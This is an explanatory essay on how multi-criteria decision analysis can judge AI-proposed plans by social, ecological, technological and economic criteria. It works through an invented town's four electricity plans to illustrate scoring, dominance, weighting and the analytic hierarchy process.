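# Judging AI Decisions by Social, Ecological, Technological and Economic Criteria, and the Problem of Weighing Them

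## What is weighed when an AI system proposes a plan

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now draft plans and, in some settings, carry them out. These plans can be good in some respects and bad in others. A plan for a town's electricity may be cheap but leave one district without power for hours, or supply every district but destroy a wetland. To judge such a plan, someone has to describe how it performs in each respect that matters and decide how much each should count. Most of the vocabulary for both tasks comes from multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), a family of formal methods for comparing options on several criteria at once.

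Software already settles such questions, often without anyone having debated the answer. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) describes how a self-driving car's planning module rates each candidate path for safety, comfort, progress and energy use, then takes the path with the highest weighted total. Engineers tune the weights on test scenarios, and Wang notes that nobody defends the resulting weights as a moral view of how to distribute risk. Wang's other example is the allocation of donor livers, where one possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor's hospital. Whoever sets that penalty decides, before any organ arrives, how much equal access across regions is worth against other goods, such as fewer deaths overall.

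AI systems now draw up whole electricity plans. In *Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (Lee, Roy and colleagues, 2026), two language models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, plan five electricity systems in four countries. The models choose which technologies a plan may use and within what bounds. An optimisation program then works out what to build and how to run it hour by hour for a year, and a second program checks voltages and currents on representative local networks. The models read the results, revise the design and decide when to stop. From each search, the framework keeps the cheapest plan that passes the physical checks and stays under a fixed yearly ceiling on carbon dioxide. All forty searches produced such a plan.

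That selection rule already includes a judgement about what counts. Plans must keep emissions within the ceiling but get no credit for reducing them further, and the cheapest plan that passes is selected. In Brazil, the agents' plans for 2035 include about 120 gigawatts of wind power and no batteries, while the national plan has about 50 gigawatts of wind and 6.6 of batteries. The agents' plans and the national plan use different assumptions about demand, resources and construction, so the difference between them does not measure error. Still, a plan can evidently pass every check and differ greatly from the one human planners chose.

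A prompt can also set a priority by accident. In *Integrating Agentic Artificial Intelligence with High-Performance Computing for Grid Planning*, Konjicija and Peleš (2026) asked four language models to find the most critical lines in a synthetic regional power network, ranking them by the cost increase, voltage violation or infeasibility that would follow if a line failed. All four identified the line whose loss raises costs most, by 21.6%. Two other failures leave the network with no workable way to run. Three models found only one of these, and the fourth found neither. Konjicija and Peleš say the agents put cost ahead of feasibility because the prompt listed cost first, although a power engineer would treat a possible blackout as more serious.

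### The plan and the planner

An AI system that proposes a plan also uses electricity, hardware and money itself, and can be judged for that. In *Sustainable AI*, van Wynsberghe (2021) separates "AI for sustainability", the use of AI towards ends such as clean energy, from "the sustainability of AI", which concerns the footprint of building and running AI systems. She argues that nobody can achieve the first while ignoring the second. The evidence includes a 2019 estimate by Strubell and colleagues that training a single language model can emit about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly what five cars emit over their lifetimes.

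That is about 270 tonnes. Lee and colleagues set a yearly emissions ceiling of 142 million tonnes for South Africa's power system in 2035. Even if training the model had emitted a thousand times as much, the total would be about 0.2% of one year's ceiling, so for a national power plan the quality of the decision matters far more than the model's footprint. The footprint can matter more than the decision when the task is minor, and van Wynsberghe's call for a proportionality test is strongest in those cases.

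The planner's footprint should also be kept separate from the effects of its plans because it cannot change how they rank. Once the planner has drawn up four plans, it has used the same energy whichever one the town adopts. Its footprint matters when deciding whether to use that planner at all, or one that uses less energy. That comparison requires records of computing effort, which are beginning to appear. Lee and colleagues counted 90.6 million tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) going in and 1.3 million coming out over their forty searches. Konjicija and Peleš counted between about 18,600 and 197,400 tokens per search, depending on the task and the model. Converting tokens into energy or carbon also requires facts about the hardware and its power supply. If a plan needs an AI system in order to run, however, as with automatic control of the grid, that system's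 consumption should be counted among the plan's results.

### Where MCDA comes from

*Short MCDM History*, by Steuer and Zionts, traces multiple criteria decision making back to Benjamin Franklin, who supposedly wrote the arguments for and against a decision on two sides of a sheet and struck out arguments of equal importance until only one side had any left. *An Early History of Multiple Criteria Decision Making* (Köksalan, Wallenius and Zionts, 2013) also discusses the French engineer Borda and the economists Edgeworth and Pareto. The modern methods grew out of post-war mathematics and operations research. Kuhn and Tucker considered problems with several objectives in 1951, and Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson published the essentials of goal programming in 1955. In the mid-1960s, Bernard Roy and colleagues in France developed ELECTRE, a family of methods that compare options pair by pair.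 In a 1976 book, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa extended decision theory, the theory of consistent choice under uncertainty, to outcomes with several attributes. The British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis* (Department for Communities and Local Government, 2009) calls their book the first complete exposition of multi-criteria decision analysis.

The manual teaches the method using a family's choice of toaster, but people have used it for much more serious decisions. In the 1980s, analysts ranked five possible sites for nuclear waste disposal in the United States. The government department responsible then chose the sites ranked first, third and fifth for further study. Forty-six lawsuits and a congressional investigation followed. The investigation supported the analysis and found the department's decision process flawed. In Britain, the Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory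 Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) restricts the method to narrowing a long list of options when public spending is involved. Officials must then compare the shortlisted options by cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. The guide also presents MCDA as an aid to decision-makers, since a model rarely captures everything relevant to a decision.

### Four power plans for a town

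Suppose an AI planner offers a town four plans for its electricity supply, A, B, C and D. The town and its figures are invented. Each plan is an *option*, one of the courses of action being compared. The town's concerns fall under four broad *dimensions*: social, ecological, technological and economic. A dimension is too broad to measure, so the town needs at least one *criterion* within each, a single thing it can measure to judge the options. Finding good criteria is a separate problem, so the example takes one per dimension as given.

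The social criterion is the number of hours a year without power in the worst-served district, since an average over the whole town would hide differences between districts. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* gives the example of a power-distribution strategy that is cheap and keeps voltages stable, but leaves disadvantaged neighbourhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones. The ecological criterion is the area of wetland lost, in hectares. The technological criterion is the share of the town's demand that the plan can still meet during a fault on the wider grid, and the economic criterion is yearly cost in millions of euros. A *performance table* shows every option's result on every criterion.

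| Plan | Outages in worst-served district (hours a year) | Wetland lost (hectares) | Demand met during a grid fault | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 80% | €22m |
| B | 4 | 45 | 95% | €24m |
| C | 6 | 5 | 75% | €32m |
| D | 20 | 15 | 50% | €26m |

So far the table holds only predictions. Ecologists can settle a dispute over whether plan B would destroy 45 hectares without asking how much a hectare matters. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for testing autonomous systems that uses the same division between predicting outcomes and valuing them. One statistical model learns how a scenario leads to measured outcomes such as cost and resilience. A second model learns how a stakeholder values those outcomes from a series of choices between two options (in the experiments, a language model stands in for the stakeholder). The second model uses only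 the outcomes, not the design that produced them.

Hours, hectares, percentages and euros do not add up to anything. Many methods therefore convert each result to a *score* on a common range, here 0 to 100, with higher always better. The town first fixes a worst and a best level for each criterion: 20 and 0 hours, 50 and 0 hectares, 50% and 100% of demand, €40m and €20m. The score is then the share of the distance from worst to best that the plan has covered:

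score = 100 × (result − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Plan A's 12 hours is 8 hours from the worst level on a 20-hour range, so it scores 40. Its 80% is 30 points above the worst level on a 50-point range, so it scores 60. The same formula works when less is better, as with cost, because the signs cancel.

| Plan | Social | Ecological | Technological | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
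| B | 80 | 10 | 90 | 80 |
| C | 70 | 90 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 0 | 70 | 0 | 70 |

Only differences between scores on the same criterion are meaningful, as with temperatures in degrees Celsius. A score of 0 marks the bottom of the range that the town chose, so Plan D can score 0 on the technological criterion and still keep half the town supplied during a fault. Ratios between scores can also mislead. Plan B's outage score of 80 is twice Plan A's 40, but the worst-served district would spend a third as long without power under B as under A, not half.

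The straight-line formula assumes that cutting outages from 20 hours to 16 is worth exactly as much as cutting them from 4 to none, and people may well disagree. The Government Analysis Function gives a call-centre example in which value does not rise in a straight line. Raising capacity from 80 to 100 calls an hour adds 50 points, while raising it from 180 to 200 adds only about 10. Scores also depend on the range chosen. The town set its ranges independently of the four plans, so adding a fifth would not change the existing scores. If it had used the worst and best results among the plans as end points, a new plan could have changed those scores.

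Many methods turn scores into a decision by giving each criterion a *weight*, which sets how much its score counts in the total. Weights make sense only if the town accepts *compensation*, letting a gain on one criterion make up for a loss on another. Moving from plan A to plan B, for example, gives the worst-served district eight more hours of power a year and lets the town meet 95% of its demand during a fault, up from 80%. The town also loses another 35 hectares of wetland and pays €2m more each year. Whether the gains make up for the losses is a question about values that a more accurate performance table would not answer.

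### What dominance settles

An option *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Plan A dominates plan D because it has fewer outage hours (12 against 20), destroys less wetland (10 hectares against 15), covers more of the demand in a fault (80% against 50%) and costs less (€22m against €26m). A therefore serves the town better than D on these criteria, however the town ranks its concerns. This comparison needs only agreement on which direction is better for each criterion, without weights, compensation or scores.

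A dominates D only on the criteria in the table. When one option dominates another, the Department for Communities and Local Government advises asking whether the dominated option has some merit that the criteria omit. If D could be ready three years before A, for example, the town might have a reason to reconsider it. The Government Analysis Function recommends analysing cost separately from the other criteria. Two of the six options in its worked example are dominated, but it would be premature to drop them before looking at cost, because they might be cheap. This objection doesn't apply to the town's table, which already includes cost. The town should still keep D on file in case A falls through, because D spares more wetland than B and costs less than C, so neither of them dominates it.

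After D is removed, the check cannot eliminate any more options. A beats B on wetland and cost but loses on outages and cover during a fault. A beats C on cover and cost but loses on outages and wetland. B beats C on everything except wetland, where it loses by 40 hectares. Preferring B to C because it wins on three of the four criteria would assume that all four matter equally, which nobody has established. A, B and C form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options that no other available option dominates.

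A plan can easily qualify for the frontier. A fifth plan that matched A on outages and cover, spared one more hectare of wetland and cost €39m a year would also qualify, although hardly anyone would pay an extra €17m a year for a hectare. With many criteria, almost any option is best at something, and the Department for Communities and Local Government notes that dominance is rare in practice. Planners therefore use dominance as a first filter. Konjicija and Peleš's system removes the dominated variants of a network plan, counting every workable variant as better than every unworkable one, and then by default ranks the rest by generation cost. For the town, the same default would put plan A first, because it is the cheapest. Under the British guidance *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, officials use MCDA "if no option dominates", to assess the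 remaining trade-offs.

There are four main views on what the town should do next. The first is that it should put all the criteria on a single scale, weight the scores and adopt the plan with the highest total. The second is that it should limit how far gains can offset losses, so that a large enough loss of wetland, for instance, would rule out a plan however much money it saved or however many outages it prevented. The third, held by some philosophers, is that two of the remaining plans may not be equally good even though neither is better, in which case they have no correct ranking. The fourth is that the AI system should show what each plan gives up for what it gains, and the people of the town should choose.

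## Drawing criteria from the social, ecological, technological and economic dimensions

The town's performance table has one criterion for each dimension, and choosing those four already favoured some plans over others. If the town had chosen carbon emissions as its ecological criterion, the table would not include wetland, and plan B's one serious fault would not appear.

### From a concern to a number

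A dimension such as "ecological" does not specify what anyone wants, so the next step is to state an *objective*. *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) describes an objective as something the decision-maker wants to achieve by making the decision. "Keep the wetland and its wildlife" is an example. A *criterion*, such as wetland loss, narrows the objective down. An *indicator* is the quantity that someone observes or calculates to judge a plan on that criterion, and the last step is to choose its unit.

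| Dimension | Objective | Criterion | Indicator | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | Spare every district long outages | Supply in the worst-served district | Forecast time without power there | Hours a year |
| Ecological | Keep the wetland and its wildlife | Wetland loss | Area that builders would drain or cover | Hectares |
| Technological | Keep the town running when the wider grid fails | Supply during a fault | Demand that the plan still meets in a simulated fault | Per cent |
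| Economic | Keep electricity affordable | Cost of supply | Running costs plus a yearly share of building costs | Millions of euros a year |

*Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* reports that decision analysts recommend this order, starting from what people really care about and breaking it down until they reach something measurable. In practice, people are often given a ready-made list of measures and never get to consider their objectives. An AI planner would put the town's residents in that position if it handed them a finished performance table.

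Energy planners can usually use existing measures. Mesa Estrada, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Decision support for energy system transformation*, name environmental life-cycle assessment, levelised cost of electricity and social life-cycle assessment as methods for the different dimensions. An environmental life-cycle assessment adds up a power plant's emissions and use of materials from mining to demolition, then divides them by the electricity the plant delivers. Climate impact is expressed in grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour. The method suits harms that are the same wherever they start, such as those from carbon dioxide emissions. But ten hectares of marsh may be full of nesting birds or nearly empty, so the town has to survey its own wetland.

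Levelised cost treats money in a similar way:

levelised cost = discounted lifetime costs ÷ discounted lifetime output

Discounting makes a euro or a megawatt-hour count for less the later it comes. Suppose a wind farm costs €100m to build and nothing to run, and delivers 100,000 megawatt-hours a year for 25 years. Its levelised cost is about €57 per megawatt-hour at a discount rate of 3% a year and about €94 at 8%. The rate matters less for a plant that spends most of its money on fuel each year, so the choice of rate can change which of the two is cheaper. Even an economic criterion such as levelised cost therefore includes a judgement about how much the future counts.

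A social life-cycle assessment covers the same stages, from mine to scrapyard, and assesses the effects on people, including injuries, low wages and forced labour. Some databases express the result as hours of work, weighted by the risk of such harms. The town's social criterion leaves these harms out because it covers outages, which affect residents, while the workers who make solar panels mostly live elsewhere. Whether to include those workers in the table depends on whom the town thinks it has obligations to, which measurement can't settle.

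These methods also share assumptions. If an engineer overestimates a turbine's output, its emissions and cost per unit of electricity both come out too low, so one mistake improves two scores. Mesa Estrada and colleagues say that the results are always interdependent for this reason, and that their different scales and types of data make them hard to combine into one figure. They also assessed 25 free software packages for multi-criteria analysis and found that problem structuring, the stage at which people work out their objectives and criteria, was among the weak points.

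### Criteria published for AI systems

Several groups have published criteria for AI, but most of these judge the system and the organisation behind it, so they help less with judging a plan that the system proposes. *Broadening the perspective for sustainable AI* (Rohde, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) reviews 112 academic publications and eight existing impact assessments, and presents the SCAIS framework (Sustainability Criteria and Indicators for Artificial Intelligence Systems), which has 19 criteria and 67 indicators. Six of the criteria, with 11 indicators, concern governance, such as whether the organisation has a way to receive complaints. The rest are six social criteria with 23 indicators, four ecological ones with 22 and three economic ones with 11. The framework has no technological dimension, and "technical reliability & human supervision" is a social criterion.

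"Sustainability potential in application" is the criterion most directly relevant to decisions. Its indicators include whether the system's target function, the quantity it optimises, reflects sustainability. An AI planner could score well on this criterion by counting emissions in its search. On most of the other criteria, the planner would score the same whether it recommended plan A or plan D.

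Many of the indicators record practices rather than results. The criterion "energy consumption" has seven indicators, and none measures how much energy is used. They cover, for example, whether developers considered energy use, preferred simpler models, reused existing ones or compressed them. An organisation could do all of this and still use more electricity every year because it trained more models.

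The framework is part of *SustAIn*, a project that ran from November 2020 to January 2024 and was run by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making. AlgorithmWatch's *Assessing the Sustainability of AI* (2022) lists the 13 social, ecological and economic criteria but omits the six on governance. Its *How Sustainable Is My AI?* (2023) gives the indicator for one of the 13, "self-determination and data protection". The indicator is "ensuring informational self-determination", which an organisation can meet by telling people how it will use their data and letting them opt out. It has no unit of measurement.

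Organisations can still use the project's online questionnaire, which rates their answers in traffic-light colours. According to Rohde and colleagues, it adds up points within each of ten groups of questions. They describe no total across the groups and leave conflicts between dimensions for society to negotiate. For example, a company that moves its computing to the cloud may save energy but strengthen the few firms that dominate the cloud market.

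In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) drew on this framework for an audit of AI projects that claim to do good. Auditors hold at least four interviews with a project's staff, covering 68 topics and 218 questions. They then rate the project on 32 criteria in six clusters: governance; transparency and participation; facts about the model and data; and the social, environmental and economic dimensions. Each rating is one of five colours from green to red, and Züger and colleagues describe no overall mark.

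The audit considers a project's effects as well as how its system works. In *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple*, Züger told Döbereiner that the auditors ask whether a project reaches its goal and whether a much simpler method would solve the problem. They judge the whole project, though, not the individual decisions its system makes. The method has since become shorter. *Impact AI*, the project page of HIIG, the Berlin institute where Züger works, lists 25 criteria. Its first case study covers Full Fact AI, software that finds claims in the media for human fact-checkers to examine.

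*The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence* (Gaffney, Luers and colleagues, 2025) sets out a much broader principle with three criteria. AI should speed up the move to sustainable production and consumption, or at least not obstruct it. Access to AI tools for sustainability should be fair, without concentrations of power. AI should also support social cohesion, trust and reliable information. These are closer to objectives than to criteria in the town's sense, because the paper fixes no indicators or units for them. It places AI systems on a spectrum from strong alignment to strong misalignment. Strong alignment requires meeting all three criteria over a system's whole life cycle, so a system that cuts emissions but erodes trust does not qualify. The paper gives no rule for comparing two systems that fall short in different ways.

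Earth alignment applies to how people use AI as well as how they build it, so it bears on decisions. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* gives the example of logistics software that lowers the emissions of each delivery but enables more consumption, so that total harm rises. This is the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads to greater use. Cheap electricity under plan A could have the same effect, and the town's table would not show it.

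In one scheme that combines its criteria, *Toward a Rational and Ethical Sociotechnical System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Dubljevic, List and colleagues (2021) asked a panel of experts to compare four policies on 13 harms and eight benefits. The policies were today's traffic, self-driving cars without regulation, regulated private ownership and regulated commercial fleets. The experts rated each policy on every item and gave each item a weight. Multiplying the ratings by the weights and adding them up produced one total for harms and another for benefits, and regulated fleets did best on both. The experts judged public policies towards a technology, not any particular car's software or the decisions it makes on the road.

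### What a good set requires

Decision analysts since Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book have held that a set of criteria should be complete, measurable, free of redundancy, separable and small. No set meets all five requirements perfectly, if only because adding criteria to make a set more complete also makes it larger.

A set of criteria is *complete* if any two plans with the same results on every criterion would be equally good. The town can check this by imagining a plan that has the same figures as plan A but also evicts twenty families to make room for a substation. If anyone thinks that plan is worse, the table is missing a criterion. Rohde and colleagues added their governance criteria only after settling the others, when they saw how much depended on the way organisations run AI development.

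A criterion is *measurable* if someone can find out how each option does on it with reasonable effort. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the literature under seven principles from a European Commission expert group. They found a range of established metrics for fairness, but offered mostly starting points for the other six principles, such as accountability and transparency. An evaluator who kept only the criteria with established metrics would judge AI largely on fairness.

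*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* recommends that each measure be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. The number of hours without power does well on most of these properties. A constructed scale, such as the five colours in Züger and colleagues' audit, can easily be ambiguous, because two auditors may disagree about what counts as yellow. Züger and colleagues suggest describing best and worst cases for each assessment option.

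Redundant criteria lead to double counting. Planners in the Amazon, for example, might score dams on both river fragmentation and fish loss. Dams break up rivers, and fish that cannot reach their spawning grounds may die out, so the assessment would count that harm twice. The criteria overlap only partly, since dams also trap sediment and block boats. A planner can separate them by asking what harm fragmentation would still cause if the fish were unharmed. Any remaining harm, such as the lost sediment, can have its own criterion.

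Double counting can change a ranking. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the town averaged its four scores with equal weights. Plan A would get 67.5, B 65 and C 62.5. Now add a fifth criterion, waterbird habitat, on which every plan scores the same as on wetland. The averages become 70 for A, 54 for B and 68 for C. B falls behind C although nobody has learned anything new about either plan. (Splitting one criterion into two can also shift its weight, even when the parts do not overlap.)

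The study of self-driving cars has overlaps of this kind. Its list of harms includes injuries to others, and its list of benefits includes a decrease in pedestrian injuries and deaths, so a policy that makes streets safer can be credited twice. Traffic jams are also used as an example for both the harm of lost time and the benefit of preserving the environment. The double counting probably did not decide the result, because regulated fleets came out ahead on harms and benefits separately, but it may have exaggerated their lead.

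Criteria are *separable* if people can say what an improvement on one is worth without checking the results on the others. Suppose the town replaced its social criterion with two, outage hours in the north and outage hours in the south. Five extra hours in the north might seem tolerable if the south had long outages too, but unfair if the south had none, so no fixed score for the north could be right in both cases. The town could avoid this problem by counting only the hours in the worst-served district, but it would then ignore outages everywhere else.

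The set should also be small, because every criterion needs data, a weight and people's attention. Züger and colleagues checked a draft of their audit for gaps and redundancies and tried to reduce the number of questions, but still ended up with 218. The town can leave out any criterion on which all its options do equally well, such as the AI planner's own electricity use.

### When a proxy replaces the thing that matters

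A *proxy* is an indirect measure of something that is harder to measure. Hectares of wetland are a proxy if the town mainly cares about wildlife. Suppose all the local herons nest on the same five hectares. If plan C destroyed those five and plan A destroyed ten others, C would still have the higher ecological score. An AI planner that searched thousands of designs for the smallest loss of area could make this worse, since nothing in its search would steer it away from small patches rich in wildlife.

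People also tend to give proxies too much weight. In *Preferences for Proxy Attributes*, Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues (1987) asked people to weigh the cost of pollution control first against pollution-related illness, and then against the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. To be consistent, someone who would spend €10,000 to prevent one case of illness, and who believes that 100 tonnes of emissions cause one case, should spend €100 to prevent a tonne (these figures are invented). Nearly all the participants gave emissions more weight than this reasoning supports. The bias was large enough to cause a substantial loss in a simulated policy decision.

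Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. In the one that fitted best, people rely on a general attitude about which objectives matter more and do not work out how much of one they would trade for another. Residents could easily do the same with wetland, giving each hectare the importance they attach to nature as a whole. If so, a survey of where the birds nest would improve the decision more than another debate about the weight.

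### Whether four dimensions are the right division

Sustainability schemes commonly have three dimensions, and neither Rohde and colleagues nor Züger and colleagues add technology as a fourth. One argument for leaving it out is that technological merit matters only as a means. The town wants power during a grid fault for social and economic reasons, such as keeping clinics open and freezers cold. If other criteria already cover these benefits, adding a technological criterion counts them twice. That would happen in the town's table if the forecast of outage hours included outages caused by faults on the wider grid.

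But this argument would also remove the economic dimension, since money matters only for what people can do with it. The town keeps cost in its table because nobody can list everything that the €10m a year difference between plans A and C would otherwise pay for. Similarly, supply during a fault can be a criterion because nobody knows which faults will occur or who will need power when they do. It seems reasonable to use a means as a criterion when its benefits are too many or too uncertain to measure, provided no other criterion counts them.

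Procedure is harder to include as a criterion, because whether residents had a say depends on how the town chooses and is usually the same for every plan. A plan for a power cooperative would be an exception, since it would give residents control afterwards. Züger and colleagues hold that the public interest partly emerges from a fair process of negotiation, so they look for participation, public justification and openness to outside checks instead of trying to certify that a project serves the public interest. On that view, the AI planner could not fill in a column for the public interest before the residents had met.

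Rights can be listed among the social criteria, where AlgorithmWatch puts data protection, but scoring them turns them into something that other benefits can outweigh. If a plan loses ten points for evicting a family, it can make up those points by providing enough cheap electricity. People who believe in a right against eviction usually mean that cheap electricity is not a good enough reason to evict a family. A town that agreed with them would exclude plans that involve eviction before scoring the rest.

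Ecological and social criteria both tend to leave out individual animals. Ecologists mostly count species, populations and habitats, so a plan that killed many herons each year but left the population stable might lose no ecological points. The social criteria are about people. McCormack and Bendechache list "other sentient beings" under the European principle of societal and environmental well-being, but none of the 67 indicators in the SCAIS framework mentions animals. Gaffney and colleagues define Earth alignment as stewardship "for the benefit of humankind".

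Defenders of the four dimensions can reply that they are a checklist, not a theory of value. Rohde and colleagues call their own division "ideal-typical" and say that the dimensions interact. On a checklist, heron deaths can go under either "social" or "ecological", as long as they appear only once. The headings are useful if they help the town notice a concern it would have missed, and the town can always add another heading.

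This works only if the dimensions have no weight of their own. Suppose a planner gives the social, ecological and economic dimensions a third of the total weight each, then divides each third equally among its criteria. Rohde and colleagues have six social criteria and three economic ones, so each economic criterion would count twice as much as each social one. Moving a criterion to another dimension could also change which plan ranks first.

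Züger and colleagues favour a model that ranks the environment first, society second and the economy last, because society and the economy depend on the biosphere. That dependence is real, but the town can't derive weights for this particular choice from it. People who accept it may still think that eight fewer hours of outages are worth 35 hectares of marsh.

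## The case for a single scale

If the town chooses plan A over plan B, it implicitly values the wetland and money it keeps at least as much as the shorter outages and better fault cover that B offers. Supporters of a single scale argue that because any choice between plans on the Pareto frontier implies something about exchange rates, people should state those rates openly, where others can check them. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as the gain on one objective that makes up for a given loss on another. He considers well-stated trade-offs essential to good decisions with several objectives and describes 12 common mistakes in setting them.

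Using the same rate at every site also helps the town avoid waste. Suppose it pays €1m a year to save a hectare of marsh at one site and refuses to pay €0.2m a year to save an equally good hectare at another. Reversing both decisions would save the same area for €0.8m a year less, so even someone who dislikes putting a price on marsh has reason to object to the original decisions.

This argument is hard to resist, but it doesn't establish what the rate should be. The rate needn't be constant, since the town could reasonably pay more per hectare as marsh became scarcer. The argument also assumes that the town has a rate, which philosophers who believe in unranked options deny.

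### The additive value model

The usual formula for a single scale is the *additive value model*:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ), where w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1

Here x₁ is a plan's result on one criterion, v₁ is the value function that turns that result into a score, and w₁ is the criterion's weight. Slides published by INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, call this the most common value model in multi-objective decision analysis and describe the value functions as a "common currency". They cite Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book for the approach.

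The formula is valid only if preferences meet certain conditions, including *mutual preferential independence*, which applies the earlier requirement of separability to trade-offs within any group of criteria. To test it, an analyst could ask residents how much they would pay each year to save ten hectares of wetland if the worst-served district had 4 hours of outages, and then ask again with 20 hours. If they would pay €4m in the first case but only €1m in the second, no fixed weights for wetland and cost can represent both answers.

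Independence is also sufficient for some additive formula to reproduce the person's ranking when at least three criteria matter and preferences change smoothly. If only two criteria matter, a further condition is needed. If independence fails, the town can redefine its criteria, as it did when it chose to count outages only in the worst-served district. It can also add terms that multiply scores together, but with four criteria the full model has 15 constants to estimate instead of four.

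The differences between scores must also be meaningful, not just their order. Suppose the town knew only how A, B and C ranked on each criterion, and gave three points for the best result, two for the middle one and one for the worst. B would get 9 points, A 8 and C 7. B wins because ranking counts the step from A's 10 hectares to B's 45 the same as the step from C's 5 to A's 10. With the town's actual scores and equal weights, A comes first.

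An analyst can give the differences between scores a meaning by asking the residents for a midpoint, the number of hours h for which cutting outages from 20 hours to h is worth as much to them as cutting them from h to none. If they say ten, the straight-line score is right. If they say six, the last few hours matter more to them than the earlier ones, and a plan with six hours of outages should score 50 instead of 70.

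### What the weights mean

In the additive model, a criterion's weight gives the value of moving from the bottom of its range to the top, compared with the same move on the other criteria. This is narrower than the criterion's general importance, which is how people often read a weight. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) describes weights as scaling constants based on the decision-maker's value trade-offs.

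*Swing weighting* elicits that comparison directly, and *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* treats it as the critical element of the method. The residents imagine a plan with the worst level on every criterion: 20 hours of outages, 50 hectares lost, 50% of demand met in a fault and a cost of €40m. They then choose one criterion to move to its best level. Suppose they choose outages. That move, or swing, gets 100 points, and they score the other swings against it. If saving all 50 hectares seems half as valuable, it gets 50 points. Suppose meeting all demand during a fault and saving €20m also get 50 points each. Dividing each score by the total of 250 gives a weight of 0.4 for the social criterion and 0.2 each for the ecological, technological and economic criteria.

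A criterion with a wider range should get a larger weight. However, *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* showed in experiments that people who rate "importance" directly tend to ignore the range.

With equal weights, plan A's total is 0.25 × 40 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 90 = 67.5. The next table gives the totals for three sets of weights, along with the exchange rates they imply.

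| Weights (social, ecological, technological, economic) | A | B | C | Value of one less outage hour, per year | Value of one hectare, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | **67.5** | 65 | 62.5 | €1m | €0.4m |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 62 | **68** | 64 | €2m | €0.4m |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 | 64.5 | 57 | **69.5** | €2.3m | €0.9m |

With equal weights, the rates follow from the ranges. One hectare is a fiftieth of the ecological range, or 2 points, and €1m is a twentieth of the economic range, or 5 points, so a hectare is worth two-fifths of €1m, or €0.4m a year. Using equal weights is still a judgement, because it implies that the town would be willing to pay up to €0.4m a year for a hectare.

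The whole comparison can be done in money. At these rates, A's advantages over B are worth €16m a year, made up of €14m for 35 hectares and €2m in lower costs. B's advantages are worth €14m a year, made up of €8m for eight hours and €6m for 15 percentage points of cover at €0.4m each. A is therefore better by €2m a year.

Plan D can never win because another plan dominates it, and a weighted total with strictly positive weights always picks an option that no other dominates. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) relies on this textbook result. But each of the other three plans comes first under one of the sets of weights. Supporters of a single scale can accept this, since the residents now know what they are arguing about. Someone who backs C with the last set of weights has to defend paying about €0.9m a year for a hectare, and someone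 who backs A with equal weights has to explain why sparing the worst-served district an hour without power is worth only €1m.

Residents who find swings hard to judge could answer simpler questions. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, use Keeney's advice to work out fundamental objectives, then combine them into a weighted sum that an AI system can learn to maximise. To find the weights, they ask someone to choose between pairs of made-up outcomes. In the town, the planner might ask residents whether they would rather have 10 fewer hours of outages or 25 more hectares of wetland. Each change is worth 50 points on its own scale, so if residents choose fewer outages, the social weight is at least as large as the ecological one, and the planner can discard all weights that are inconsistent with that choice. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion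 to the number of criteria.

Shi and Knox choose each question so that either answer is compatible with all the earlier ones. They consider this an advantage because there are no conflicts to resolve, but it also means that someone with inconsistent preferences would never discover the inconsistency.

Some methods calculate weights without asking anyone about trade-offs. Akay and colleagues work on military simulations with too many scenarios for a commander to judge each choice, so they derive the weights from how much each measure varies. In their example, casualties should get less weight if they stay high in every scenario, because they then do little to distinguish the options. Such weights may help to tell courses of action apart, but they are not exchange rates between the measures. Akay and colleagues accept that this is a different kind of importance, and they assume that the decision-maker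 has already built value judgements into the scales.

### The analytic hierarchy process

The *analytic hierarchy process* (AHP), which Thomas Saaty set out in a 1980 book, does look for muddled preferences. A panel compares the criteria two at a time on a scale from 1, for equal importance, to 9, for extreme importance of one over the other. The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal, so if outages are twice as important as wetland, wetland counts half as much as outages. In the full method, the panel also compares the options in pairs on each criterion. Here is a possible matrix for the town's criteria:

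| | Social | Ecological | Technological | Economic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Social** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Ecological** | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| **Technological** | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Economic** | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |

The panel considers wetland as important as cover during a fault, and cover as important as cost, which is inconsistent with its judgement that wetland is three times as important as cost.

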